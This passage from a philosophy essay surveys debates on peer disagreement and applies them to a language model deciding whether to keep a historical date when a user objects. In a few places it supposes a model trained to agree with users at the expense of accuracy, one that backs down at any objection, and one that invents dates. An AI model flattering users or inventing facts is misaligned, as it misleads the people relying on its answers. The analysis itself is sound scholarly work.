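In this argument, strong justification doesn't break the symmetry by itself, but it makes an innocent mistake unlikely, so that only a serious impairment could explain the disagreement. The restaurant bill is different because sober, rested people often make mistakes in addition, and nobody knows their own condition well enough to rule out a small slip. Barker also points out that if Lackey had got the street from Google Maps, knowing that she was sober wouldn't rule out an error in the map. A model is often in that position. If its training documents gave a wrong date, nothing about its own condition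 would reveal the error.

Barker concludes that the argument works in very few disagreements. People in good condition make mistakes about politics, economics, philosophy and even what time a film starts. Lackey's view would therefore require people to give way almost as often as conciliationism does.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument respects Independence, the conciliationist principle against discounting a peer on grounds taken from the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the view as rejecting Independence, because it uses the strength of one's case for the disputed claim to help discredit the peer. Barker thinks that Lackey avoids violating the principle, since she knows that she is sober independently of where the restaurant is. The answer depends largely on why she thinks an innocent mistake is unlikely. Her reason is independent of the dispute if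 it is that people rarely forget where their favourite restaurant is, but not if it is that the restaurant is obviously on Michigan Avenue.

### One dissenter and many

Lackey argues that her rivals also have trouble accounting for the number of people who disagree. Nonconformists face what she calls the One against Many problem. If a single peer's dissent carries no weight, it is hard to explain why the dissent of a hundred should. Kelly used the rejected proof to raise a similar problem.

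Conformists face the converse problem, Many against One. Suppose ten doctors independently reach the same diagnosis and an eleventh rejects it. If one of the ten must move halfway towards any peer who dissents, the eleventh doctor influences her more than the nine who agree with her. This seems to be a problem only for conformists who consider each dissenter in isolation, since a conformist who counts all eleven opinions would hardly move.

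On Lackey's view, how far someone should revise a belief depends on how well justified it already is. If nine colleagues agree with a doctor's diagnosis, it is better justified before the eleventh doctor gives an opinion. Personal information presumably also gives someone less reason to dismiss a disagreement as more people disagree, because it is much harder to suppose that a hundred people who have never met are all unwell in the same way than that one neighbour is unwell.

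A deployed model may never have evidence that many people disagree with it. If it keeps no record between conversations, a hundred users might tell it that its date for a treaty is wrong, but in each conversation it would have only that user's objection.

### Strong justification that a remark can overturn

Christensen describes a case in which very strong justification does not protect a belief from disagreement. You hold a ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The ticket shows three six-digit numbers, and their sum is your entry. I add them up, find that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and become even surer that you have lost. You add them up too and exclaim that you have won. I should now take seriously the possibility that you are right.

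Suppose, for example, that each of us adds wrongly 1% of the time, and that a wrong sum matches the winning number one time in a million. The chance that your ticket won and I added wrongly is about one in 100 million. The chance that it lost and you reached the winning number by adding wrongly is about the same. My confidence that you lost should therefore fall from 99.999999% to about 50%. Knowing that I am sober doesn't help, because sober people add wrongly too. Lackey's argument works only for beliefs that a person could hardly get wrong without being seriously impaired, and strong justification doesn't guarantee that.

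Besong raises a related objection. He thinks Lackey accepts a principle he calls Immunity, under which disagreement cannot defeat a strongly justified belief if the believer knows more about their own cognitive condition than about the other party's. People nearly always know more about their own, so disagreement would hardly ever defeat such beliefs.

Besong's main counterexample adapts a well-known case by Lehrer and Paxson. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognises him as a student, Tom Grabit. When Keith calls out Tom's name, the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who also knows Tom, says that Tom had said he would be thousands of miles away at a conference, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith's belief was strongly justified, and he knows more about his own condition than about Terence's, so Immunity permits him to stay just as confident, which Besong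 thinks would be plainly dogmatic.

He also extends the library case by having Eva explain that engineering students have been projecting holograms of animals, including a bird, around the campus, and that the holograms are visible only from certain angles. Under Immunity, Lackey may already have concluded that something is wrong with Eva, and so may discount her explanation too.

In both examples, the dissenter explains how a person in perfect condition could have made the mistake. Keith's eyesight may be excellent, but he would have seen the same thing if the thief had been the twin. Barker's version of the argument can accommodate this, since impairment is no longer the best explanation of the disagreement. Besong allows that Lackey may have meant something weaker than Immunity.

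Language models face such cases often. Suppose a model names a country's prime minister, and the user replies that there was an election last month. The answer may have been well founded when the model's training ended, and the model may be working perfectly, but the user has explained how the answer could still be wrong, which a bare "that is wrong" would not do.

Besong considers repairing Immunity by excluding cases in which the dissenter's evidence would, if true, defeat the belief. The repaired principle fails when you and your friend Joe check a lunch bill. You get $12, first in your head and then on a calculator, while Joe gets $15 both times. Most philosophers, including Lackey, think you may keep your answer. But if Joe is right that he used the calculator correctly, your answer is wrong, so the repaired principle does not protect it. Besong concludes that any satisfactory view must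 explain how to weigh evidence by how trustworthy its source is.

Michael Bergmann's view is weaker than Immunity. In *Rational disagreement after full disclosure*, Bergmann (2009) argues that two people can both rationally continue to disagree after sharing all the relevant evidence they can think of. On his principle, learning of a disagreement defeats a belief if the believer then doubts, or ought to doubt, that they are the more trustworthy party on this occasion. This gives the right verdict about Keith, who ought to doubt that he is more trustworthy. But Bergmann doesn't say in general when someone ought to have this doubt, and thinks that few uncontroversial answers are available. Besong considers letting it depend on how things seem to the believer, but rejects this because it still seems to the dogmatic Keith that he saw Tom.

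On Bergmann's principle, doubting a belief is enough to defeat its justification, even when one ought not to doubt it. This has an odd consequence for a model that backs down whenever a user objects. If backing down counts as doubting, training that makes a model too agreeable could destroy its justification for believing the correct date of the Battle of Waterloo, however many documents support that date.

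### Knowing how reliable each party is

Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, agrees with Lackey that the right response to disagreement varies, but denies that a person's prior confidence in a claim determines how much that confidence should change. For example, someone may be justifiably sure of a claim partly because they expect nobody to dispute it, but much less sure supposing that someone does.

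Worsnip's alternative concerns how much we know about each party's reliability. I may estimate that you and I are both right 90% of the time, but base my estimate of myself on years of checking and my estimate of you on one conversation. The first estimate is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. Worsnip calls the difference "net resilience". If David, whom I know little about, says that disguised lizards run the world, my net resilience is high, so I should mostly lower my estimate of his reliability. When a dinner companion with a long record of accurate sums disagrees with me about the bill, I should mostly lower my confidence in my own figure.

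Worsnip illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White. I know that I am 90% reliable and that you are 85%, 90% or 95% reliable, but I have no idea which. If our errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the chance that we disagree is 22%, 18% or 14% respectively. If we do disagree, you are therefore most likely to be 85% reliable, and my estimate of your reliability falls from 90% to about 89.3%. Worsnip infers that I may keep more of my original confidence in the disputed answer.

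White denies that last step, and on these figures he seems to be right. Averaged over the three possibilities, the chance that I am right and you are wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, the same as the chance of the reverse. My confidence should therefore fall to 50%, however uncertain I was about you. Worsnip would have me use the lowered estimate, which gives 52%. But the estimate is lower only because of this disagreement, so using it here counts the disagreement twice. I can ignore David mainly because his claim was so improbable to begin with. Resilience matters more in later disputes, where the lowered estimate is a fair starting point.

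### Doubts about knowing one's own condition

Machuca (2024), in *Disagreement*, objects that both parties can use Lackey's argument. The neighbour also knows that he is sober and doesn't know whether Lackey is, so each can conclude that the other is impaired. People with delusions or false memories don't notice anything wrong. Once Lackey learns that her neighbour reasons exactly as she does, she needs a reason to rule out that she is the impaired one.

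Lackey imagines a case in which her roommate denies that a friend is sitting at the table. Someone has secretly given him a drug that makes him hallucinate without any noticeable signs. She grants that his belief is as reasonable as hers from his own point of view, but says it is less justified because an unreliable process produced it. Machuca replies that this difference helps only an onlooker who knows about the drug, because each person at the table needs a reason to think they are not the one who was drugged.

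He also cites psychological evidence that people know themselves poorly. Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people who did poorly on tests greatly overestimated how well they had done. Later studies found similar results among debaters, gun owners and medical students. Other research shows that false memories can be as vivid as true ones.

Much of this evidence concerns how well people judge their own skills, and a person can misjudge those and still know whether they have been drinking. It weakens Lackey's argument most in disputes where an ordinary error is possible, but the argument was of little use in those disputes anyway. The evidence about memory is more troubling because the restaurant case depends on memory, although fifteen years of visits are harder to misremember than a single event.

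### What a model could know about its condition

Besong notes that personal information can consist of knowing relevant facts, such as that one has had nothing to drink, rather than of beliefs about one's own mind. A model might therefore have some personal information even if it cannot introspect. The table gives rough equivalents of such facts for a model.

| What a person may know | Nearest equivalent for a model | How the model could come to know it |
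|---|---|---|
| "I am rested and attentive." | The conversation is short. In a very long context, a model may overlook or confuse earlier material. | The text shows roughly how long the conversation is, but not whether its length has affected this answer. |
| "Nobody has deceived or drugged me." | The instructions and supplied documents contain nothing misleading. | The model can compare them with other information, but misleading text may look ordinary. |
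| "I am not taking anything that clouds my thinking." | The operator is running the full model, not a version compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. | The operator can state this in the instructions. Otherwise, the model would need results from test questions. |
| "I am not just trying to please." | Training did not reward agreement with users at the expense of accuracy. | Documents about its training may mention this. A single conversation is weak evidence. |
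| "My memory is good for this sort of thing." | The model usually answers questions of this kind correctly. | Someone must test the model and give it the results. |

The first two equivalents concern text in front of the model, so they are the easiest to investigate. Compression is harder to detect because a compressed model has no memory of being compressed, whereas people usually remember having had a drink. Compression may also damage whatever ability the model would use to notice a problem. Agreement training is harder still to detect, because the model has no other state to compare with its present one, as a drunk person can with many sober days.

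Even complete knowledge of these facts would not tell the model in the running example which date to defend, because they are the same for both answers. The model gives the two dates in the same conversation, under the same instructions and after the same training, and a model in perfect condition can still invent a treaty date. Personal information may favour the model over the user, but only the difference in justification gives it a reason to defend the Waterloo date over the treaty date.

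### When the other party knows more

Lackey's second condition compares what someone knows about themselves with what they know about the other party. In many conversations, a model knows little about itself and almost nothing about the user, who has typed only a few words, so there is still a small asymmetry in the model's favour.

The asymmetry can disappear when two copies of one model disagree, because each has the same information about the other's training as about its own, and perhaps also about the other's instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Matheson accepts that personal information can legitimately break a symmetry, but thinks nobody would have this advantage in a suitably idealised disagreement. Two copies with identical instructions come close to that ideal.

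The asymmetry can also reverse. Suppose the operator tells the model that the user is an archivist who catalogues treaties, but not whether the model has been compressed. The model then has more information about the user's reliability than about its own. Worsnip mentions such cases in a footnote as unusual ones where disagreement gives someone reason to lower their estimate of themselves and give the other party's judgement more weight.

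How much this matters depends on whether the model can tell its two kinds of answer apart. Suppose, as before, that 99.9% of its answers about famous dates and 10% of its invented ones are right, and that the user judges answers correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that half of its answers are of each kind. The user is then about 17 times as likely to object to an invented date as to a famous one. If the model cannot tell which kind it has given and the user says "that is wrong", it should be about 94% confident that it made the date up and about 6% confident that the date is right. It should therefore give up its date for Waterloo as well as its date for the treaty, although a model that could tell the two kinds apart could remain about 98% confident of its date for Waterloo.

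Users have the further advantage of knowing whether they are tired and whether they have a reference book open. They can also often look up when a model's training ended, how it scored on tests and what kinds of mistake it makes. A user who runs a compressed version on a laptop probably chose it. Few people argue with someone who can look up their weaknesses like this. A user with the treaty open has more right to apply Lackey's argument to the model than the model has to apply it to the user.

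But public facts can also support the model. If it almost never gets famous dates wrong in tests, that is a reason to trust its answer about Waterloo, even if the user can read the results too. Public information can break a symmetry as long as it favours one side. Test results are also better evidence about a model than general statistics are about a person, because every copy has the same weights unless someone has altered them. But the results don't show whether the instructions in this conversation are misleading, and a model can use them only if it has them.

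### Which condition is harder to meet

Lackey's treatment of the drugged roommate suggests a broadly reliabilist view of justification. On that view, the model's answer about Waterloo can meet the first condition without any self-knowledge, and the treaty answer rightly fails it. If justification required access to what justifies a belief, the first condition would be much harder to meet, because the model would have to be able to tell the two answers apart.

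On Lackey's terms, the second condition is harder to meet. A reliable process can justify a belief without the believer's knowledge, but the believer must, by definition, have personal information. A model has to get most of this information from other people, and its users may have more of it than the model does. Meeting the condition is probably possible for Waterloo, because a malfunction bad enough to corrupt such a famous date would probably produce other obvious errors, and the model could look for them in what it had already written.

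For less famous facts, a model could answer reliably even with a fault that left few other traces. If it had no information ruling out such a fault, Lackey's view would require it to give way even when its answers were well founded.

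## The case for requiring an independent check on one's own reasoning

A model could know that it was working perfectly and still not know which of its two dates to defend. Conciliationists think it instead needs to know how often its reasoning gets questions of that kind right. They insist that it work this out without assuming that its reasoning went well this time.

### What Independence rules out

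Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, explains why people should set aside the disputed reasoning when they judge a dissenter, as Independence requires. Otherwise, they could dismiss any dissent by arguing: "My view is true, so whoever denies it is wrong this time, however reliable they usually are." A novice could use this argument against a whole field of experts, and a model could use it to defend both the date of Waterloo and the date it invented for the treaty.

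The ban covers the steps of the reasoning as well as its conclusion. If one friend in the restaurant works out that each share is $42.87 before rounding, she can't dismiss the other's $45 for being too far from $42.87. But if she set aside everything that supports her answer, she would have nothing left to judge her friend by. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the steps in dispute. If the friend accepts $42.87 and still says $45, she can count the figure against him. A user who just says "that is wrong" doesn't say which steps are in dispute, so it is unclear how much of its reasoning a model may still use.

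Independence allows people to use facts about their reasoning. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a bill with three sevens in it and a friend who is bad at sums containing sevens. The sevens are a fair reason to trust the friend less, even though they are part of the disputed sum.

### Treating one's judgment as an instrument

Calibrationism is the view that confidence should match the expected reliability of one's judgment. In an example from Christensen, Alicia learns some facts about people's birthdays, correctly deduces another, and becomes 99% confident of it. She then discovers that someone had slipped her a drug. People who become confident of such deductions while on the drug are wrong 30% of the time, though they feel clear-headed, and Alicia's own record with it is no better. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70%. She should regard herself as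 a measuring device and ask how likely a conclusion is to be true when someone in her condition is sure of it. She can't repeat the deduction and infer from its success that the drug had no effect.

Evidence about reliability can also raise confidence. A hiker who puts the chance of rain at 50% and then learns that their forecasts are usually too optimistic should think rain more likely.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, distinguishes two versions of calibrationism. The judgment version applies the reliability figure to whatever the person has concluded, and the evidence version applies it to whatever the first-order evidence actually supports. Bradley compares them to the instructions "make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6" and "correctly multiply 5 and 6". But following the evidence version seems to require access to what the evidence supports,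 and someone with that access could believe what it supports and ignore the reliability figure. Bradley thinks the judgment version is right when someone is deciding how to proceed from their present beliefs, and the evidence version is right when they have the time and ability to reconsider those beliefs.

The judgment version requires an agent to know what it has concluded and to have evidence of its reliability that doesn't depend on the dispute. The agent need not see that its reasons are good, which is the kind of access internalists usually have in mind. A model's score on a test of historical dates would be such evidence, even though it doesn't show why 1815 is the right year.

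Kelly objects that averaging opinions makes reasonable belief too easy. Christensen replies that when two people who have both misread the evidence average their opinions, they respond correctly to their disagreement but don't correct their earlier mistakes. Similarly, a model that became less confident of its treaty date would have responded properly to the user, but it would still have had no good reason to give that date in the first place.

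### How far to move

The calculation is simplest for a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand and the two parties make errors independently. Let m be the probability that the model answers correctly and u the probability that the user does. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the model is

m(1 − u) / [m(1 − u) + u(1 − m)].

| Model's reliability | User's reliability | Only the model is right | Only the user is right | Confidence the model should have after the disagreement |
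|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 95% | 70% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 89% |
| 60% | 70% | 18% | 28% | 39% |

The last two rows could describe the same model giving the same answer for the same reasons. Suppose the question is whether the two German states signed their treaty before 1835. The model might be right about 95% of yes-or-no questions about historical dates, but only 60% of those about minor treaties. If the question belongs to the broad class, the model should stand by its answer and remain 89% confident, but if it belongs to the narrow class, the model should think the user is more likely to be right.

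The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the model and the user have both learned from the same unreliable website, they will sometimes make the same mistakes, which never lead to a disagreement. In the second row, independent errors would make both wrong on 1.5% of questions. If both were wrong on 3% instead, the model alone would be right on 27% and the user alone on 2%, so the model should remain 93% confident when they disagree. Shared errors raise the confidence that the more reliable party should keep, but they make no difference if the two are equally reliable.

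### Choosing the class of questions

Christensen describes classes of belief in general terms, such as beliefs about which country a well-known city is in. Most people have good reason to trust themselves about these before they consider any particular city. He gives no rule for how broad a class should be, but one of his examples shows that beliefs based on the same evidence can belong to different classes. A doctor, Freny, uses a blood test to rule out one disease by simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical reasoning. She should remain confident in ruling out the first disease but not the second.

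A model may likewise be reliable about Waterloo and unreliable about the treaty. It can often detect from the wording that a question is obscure, and Independence lets it take this into account. But obscurity is an imperfect guide to reliability, because the training text may describe even an obscure treaty accurately. The most useful class would be questions the model can answer without making anything up, but the wording doesn't show which those are.

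Narrower classes also provide less evidence. A test might include thousands of questions about historical dates but only five about minor German treaties, and three correct answers out of five would be compatible with very different levels of reliability. This is a version of the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. Calibrationism specifies how the model should use a reliability figure, but not which of several accurate ones it should use.

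### Careful sums and absurd bills

Some disagreements seem to show that Independence is false. In Christensen's Careful Checking case, you work out a restaurant bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend appears to do the same but announces $45. Most people think you may stay confident. Lackey takes such cases as a reason to abandon Independence, since your own calculation seems to be what entitles you to dismiss your friend's.

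Christensen instead uses Lackey's idea of personal information to defend the principle. Two people who had really checked so carefully would almost never sincerely announce different answers. One of you is therefore probably joking, lying, drunk or only pretending to check, and you can rule these out more easily for yourself than for your friend. You could have prepared this argument before the bill arrived, because it relies on your having checked carefully and doesn't assume that your answer of $43 is right. Like Lackey's own argument, it doesn't extend to quick mental arithmetic, where slips are common.

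Christensen explains the denial of simple arithmetic in the same way. If a friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5, the friend is far more likely to be teasing you than sincerely disagreeing. A model could reason similarly about a user who says this, since the user may well be testing it. But the objection to the treaty date is better explained by the model having invented the date than by the user joking, because inventing details is a typical error for models.

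Lord (2013) raises a further problem in *From Independence to Conciliationism*. Suppose you calculate that each person's share of a bill is $43, and your friend says it is $700. In an earlier paper, Christensen explained such cases by saying that you know you checked your answer against common sense, and your friend's answer is so far out that he can't have done the same. Lord objects that this check was part of your original reasoning, so Independence should forbid you to mention it. Christensen could reply that you are mentioning only a fact about your reasoning, which is that you made the check. But you also have to compare $700 with the bill to see that it is absurd. That seems acceptable if you both agree on the total, since Christensen would set aside only the disputed steps.

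### When disagreements accumulate

Kelly thinks that repeated disagreement can entitle someone to stop regarding another person as a peer. Christensen uses an example about almanacs to show that conciliationists can agree. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, while the other 1%, published by Acme, are right about only 1%. You know yours is not an Acme, but you know nothing about a stranger's. If the two books disagree about one fact, you should become much less confident of what yours says. If they disagree about 17 facts in a row, the stranger almost certainly has an Acme, and you can trust your own book again, even about the first fact.

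If the facts are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, the first disagreement should reduce your confidence in the disputed fact from 98% to 60%. A second disagreement, about another fact, should raise your confidence in the first fact to 93%, and a third should raise it to more than 99%. You never have to assume that your almanac is right about any of the disputed facts, as long as you are sure beforehand that it isn't an Acme.

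A language model is reliable on some subjects and invents answers on others. If it treated its good record on battles as evidence that it was also reliable about treaties, it would conclude from 17 justified objections to its treaty dates that the user knew nothing about treaties.

### When there is little independent evidence

Independence covers only how to evaluate a dissenter, so a further rule is needed for how to respond to that evaluation. A strict rule would require people to give way unless they have independent grounds for thinking themselves more reliable. Christensen rejects this rule using the example of a stranger in a foil hat who says Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The stranger disputes almost everything one might use to judge him, which leaves almost no independent grounds for thinking oneself more reliable, so the strict rule would require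 giving up almost every belief.

Christensen prefers a rule that requires people to give way to the extent that they have strong independent grounds for thinking the other person equally reliable. He also suggests in *Formulating Independence* that thinkers with no evidence about their own reliability have some default entitlement to trust themselves.

A model that has no information about its own reliability or the user's would have to give up both dates under the strict rule but could keep both under Christensen's. To treat the dates differently, it needs some evidence that it is more reliable about one than the other.

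### Kelly's counterexamples

Christensen and Lackey report in *Introduction* (2013) that the main complaint of those who reject Independence is that it stops people who can see what the evidence supports from using that evidence. Kelly developed this complaint in *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment* (2013). In his abstract in *Online Papers*, he adds that comparisons to conflicts within one person's mind and to disagreements with one's past self also count against conciliationism.

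Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, describes Kelly's main counterexample to Independence. Someone who believes on solid historical evidence that the Holocaust occurred meets a denier who doesn't know much of that evidence. The believer should not become less confident. Kelly thinks the believer may reason that the evidence strongly supports the belief, that the denier doesn't know this evidence, and that the denier's opinion is therefore untrustworthy. This argument violates Independence because it relies on the believer's own assessment of the evidence.

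Kelly accepts that Independence can handle some cases where one party has more evidence. If you vividly remember having eggs for breakfast, you can disregard a friend who wasn't there, because people with such memories are usually right about their breakfast. Christensen replies that the believer can disregard the denier in the same way, because the denier hasn't consulted museums, university courses or historical research, which are reliable sources. Christensen thinks Kelly never describes evidence that would stop the believer from reasoning this way.

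Lord thinks this reply misses the point. Suppose you know that a former tenant, Adams, has left your flat, while Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there because letters keep arriving. Lord grants that Independence may let you disregard Priscilla, but objects that it forbids a perfectly good way of doing so, since you may mention that you have more evidence than she does but not what that evidence is.

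Christensen answers that you may cite the evidence once you have independent grounds for disregarding Priscilla, because you are then explaining where she went wrong. If citing the evidence were enough by itself to dismiss her, it should also be enough when two equally good forecasters disagree about the same data. The one who read the data correctly could dismiss the other by saying that the data support rain, which seems plainly inadequate. This reply is effective against Kelly, who agrees that the forecaster who read the data correctly should usually concede something, but less effective against a right-reasons theorist, who may think that this forecaster doesn't have to concede anything.

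### Whether total evidence is enough

Kelly also argues that Independence is unnecessary. When an expert disagrees with you, you have to add their opinion to your evidence. If your total evidence no longer supports your belief, you have no basis for calling the expert mistaken. As Christensen quotes him, Kelly concludes that the requirement to consider one's total evidence "can do all of the work that needs doing".

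Arithmetic is a problem for this proposal. If two people split a bill of $71.20 and add a 20% tip, each owes $42.72, which rounds up to $43. That answer follows from the numbers whatever anyone thinks of it. Christensen argues that someone who gave the arithmetic its full weight would therefore remain certain of $43 even if a crowd of experts denied it. The experts can lower someone's confidence only if that person at least partly sets the arithmetic aside.

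Kelly accepts the puzzle but points out that it arises even without disagreement. People know that they make mistakes, so they shouldn't be completely certain of a sum even when they work alone. He concludes that a principle about other people's opinions can't solve the puzzle. Christensen agrees and infers that Independence should cover every kind of evidence that one's reasoning has gone wrong, including evidence that one is tired or drugged.

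Two of Christensen's examples support this requirement. In a multiple-choice test, a student knows that each of five options has a 20% chance of being correct, then works out that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15 and becomes almost certain of that option. Another student does the same calculation, then learns that they have taken a drug that makes people get such calculations wrong four times in five. That student's confidence should fall to about 20%. Both students have the arithmetic and a statistic that suggests 20%, but the arithmetic outweighs the statistic only for the first. The independence requirement explains this difference, because the drug casts doubt on the second student's use of the arithmetic, whereas a rule to consider all the evidence doesn't explain it.

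The argument is weaker for historical dates. Documents make the date of Waterloo very probable, but they don't make other dates logically impossible, so a user's testimony can count against the documented date in the ordinary way. But the user's objection also suggests that the model has misread or misremembered its evidence, and the model can't assess that possibility by assuming that it read and remembered correctly.

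### Whether dogmatism has a recognisable form

Kelly has a more general doubt about rules against dogmatism. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he contrasts dogmatism with hypocrisy. One can identify hypocrites by comparing what they preach with what they do, without deciding which moral standards are correct. But Kelly thinks one can't identify dogmatic reasoning without judging how well supported the original view was. A model could defend either date by saying, "That is the correct date, so your objection is mistaken." For Kelly, this reply could be reasonable about Waterloo and dogmatic about the treaty.

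Conciliationists can reply that the argument is bad in both cases. The model may still keep its answer about the date of Waterloo, but it needs a different argument, such as that it is nearly always right about famous battles. Christensen defends this kind of reply with an example adapted from Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving. A student is taking a multiple-choice test that contains tempting wrong answers. The student rejects one option after noticing that it results from counting a number twice, but a friend who is usually just as reliable chooses it. The student seems entitled to conclude that the friend was fooled.

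Christensen then changes the test so that it contains as many correct answers that look like traps as real traps, and supposes that the friend has been right in half of their past disagreements of this kind. The student's mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but it no longer seems to justify dismissing the friend. Christensen infers that the dismissal was justified in the original test because people who think they have spotted such a trap are usually right.

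This reply defends Independence, but Kelly's point still partly holds, because conciliationists also have to look beyond the form of an argument to decide how reliable each party is and which class of questions to use. Kelly thinks that in hard cases no general rule can replace judgement about what is reasonable, and Christensen admits that neither side has a precise recipe. But the two views require different judgements. Applying Kelly's view to the treaty means judging how well the evidence supports the date 14 March 1834, whereas calibrationists can test the model on similar treaties whose dates are known, without knowing the date of this one.

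## Norms that bind an agent who cannot tell whether it meets them

Conciliationists want a model to have evidence of its own reliability before it stands by an answer. Knowledge-first epistemologists, following Timothy Williamson, explain evidence and justification in terms of knowledge, whereas most earlier epistemologists did the reverse. On their view, what a model should do when a user objects depends on what it knows or could come to know, so it may be obliged to respond in a particular way without being able to tell that it is.

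### The Knowledge Disagreement Norm

John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan set out a norm of this kind in *Disagreement Without Transparency* (2013). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives it three clauses, for a case in which one person, S, believes a claim and another, H, believes that it is false:

1. S should trust H and change sides if and only if S would thereby come to know that the claim is false.
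2. S should dismiss H and keep the belief if and only if S would, by keeping it, know that the claim is true.
3. Otherwise, S should suspend judgement.

Nobody can know something false, so the first two clauses never conflict.

In the running example, the right response depends on facts the model can't learn from the words "that is wrong". If the model knows the date of Waterloo and would still know it after the objection, it should dismiss the objection, though philosophers disagree about whether knowledge can survive such an objection. A belief in the invented treaty date could never be knowledge. If the user is an archivist who has read the treaty, trusting them would give the model knowledge that the date is wrong, so it should believe this outright rather than merely become unsure. If the user is guessing, trusting them would give the model at best a lucky true belief, so it should suspend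 judgement. These verdicts assume that models can have knowledge. Anyone who doubts that can substitute true, well-founded answers for knowledge, with some loss of precision.

The norm applies to disagreements with experts and novices as well as peers. It concerns outright belief and doesn't settle how much someone should change their degree of confidence. Its main attraction is that people who followed it would tend to end up with as much knowledge as possible.

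Commentators describe Hawthorne and Srinivasan's attitude to the norm differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue for it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think no attempt to formulate satisfying norms for disagreement can succeed, because such norms would have to depend on conditions that we can always detect, and there are none. Christensen and Lackey, who edited the volume, report that Hawthorne and Srinivasan raise difficulties for views on which someone who knows a claim should stop believing it when others disagree, but that they expect no completely satisfying solution. These accounts are compatible if the norm is the best that a knowledge-centred approach can offer but is still not completely satisfying. The chapter's subtitle, *Some Bleak Thoughts*, also suggests this reading.

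### The morning that warms gradually

A condition is luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, not even feeling cold. Srinivasan (2013) defends a version of the argument in *The Fragile Estate*.

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends so closely to whether she feels cold that she knows it whenever she is in a position to. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and suppose that:

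1. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.

She therefore knows at dawn that she feels cold. It follows that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and knows that too. If the morning lasts six hours, 21.6 million such steps lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But at noon she feels hot, so one of the three claims must be false. The third is part of the story, and Williamson keeps the second, so he rejects the first and thereby denies that feeling cold is luminous.

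Some critics reject the second claim because it resembles the premise of the ancient heap paradox, that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. But the claim has independent support. Knowledge seems to require safety, meaning that one could not easily have held a false belief in a similar situation. In one of Srinivasan's examples, a prankster has put a screen showing rain outside a window. Someone looks out and correctly believes that it is raining, but they don't know it, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

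The argument also relies on the fact that people's beliefs don't respond to tiny differences. Someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. If, in the last millisecond that she feels cold, the woman believes that she does, she is right. But she would be disposed to believe the same thing in an almost identical situation in which she no longer felt cold, and there she would be wrong. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and she doesn't know that she feels cold.

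Selim Berker objects that her belief might end exactly when the feeling does, especially if feeling cold is partly a matter of believing that one does. Srinivasan responds with a stricter safety requirement, which also rules out high confidence in a nearby falsehood. Suppose, for example, that Henrietta watches a glass drain, and her confidence that it is at least half empty reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly when this becomes true. A moment earlier it was false, and she was 79% confident of it. Srinivasan thinks this high confidence in a falsehood prevents Henrietta from knowing that the glass is at least half empty when this first becomes true. Berker thinks such a strict requirement leads to scepticism, but Srinivasan replies that people can satisfy it most of the time. The stricter requirement is the most disputable part of the argument, though the argument about language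 models does not need it.

### A thousand questions for a model

Suppose 1,000 questions about historical dates are ordered by how well the training text documents their answers, from best to worst. The first is about Waterloo and the last is about the treaty, and each is only slightly more obscure than the one before. The model answers questions like the first correctly 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points at each step, to about 10% for questions like the last. If an answer counts as well-founded when this accuracy is at least 90%, question 111, at exactly 90%, is the last with a well-founded answer, because accuracy drops to 89.91% at question 112.

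If the model's confidence that its answers are well-founded falls just as smoothly, it may judge correctly that its answer to question 111 is well-founded. But it would tend to judge the same about question 112, and there it would be wrong. Since the program picks tokens at random, the model might get question 112 right on one run and wrong on the next. Its judgement about question 111 is unsafe, so it doesn't know that its answer there is well-founded.

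This doesn't depend on vagueness, because the 90% threshold is sharp. Berker's objection doesn't apply either, because whether an answer is well-founded depends on the process that produced it, and the model can't make an answer well-founded by believing that it is.

The argument depends on the model's confidence changing smoothly. Srinivasan stresses that this is an empirical assumption about creatures like us. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% exactly when the glass became half empty, she would always know when it was half empty. Models may differ from people here, because text consists of separate tokens. There is a smallest possible change to a question, and replacing one name with another might change the model's confidence abruptly. But an abrupt change would help only if it came between questions 111 and 112, however someone worded them. Nothing in the wording shows where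 reliability drops below 90%, so it is hard to see how training could put the change in the right place.

If the assumption holds, the model gives at least one well-founded answer that it doesn't know is well-founded. This conclusion is modest, because Waterloo is 110 questions away from the line, and the argument gives no reason to think that the model can't recognise its answer there as well-founded. Srinivasan compares knowing one's own mental states to knowing where one has parked. People can fail to know this in some circumstances, but very often they do.

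If a model is equally confident about all 1,000 answers, whether it knows that its Waterloo answer is well-founded depends on which other cases count as similar. Its judgement is safe if only famous battles count, but unsafe if every question on which it forms the judgement in the same way counts, because it would also have judged its answer about the treaty well-founded. Srinivasan follows Williamson in holding that we can't define similarity independently of our judgements about who knows what. Here it seems natural to include the treaty, since the model would have made the same judgement about almost anything.

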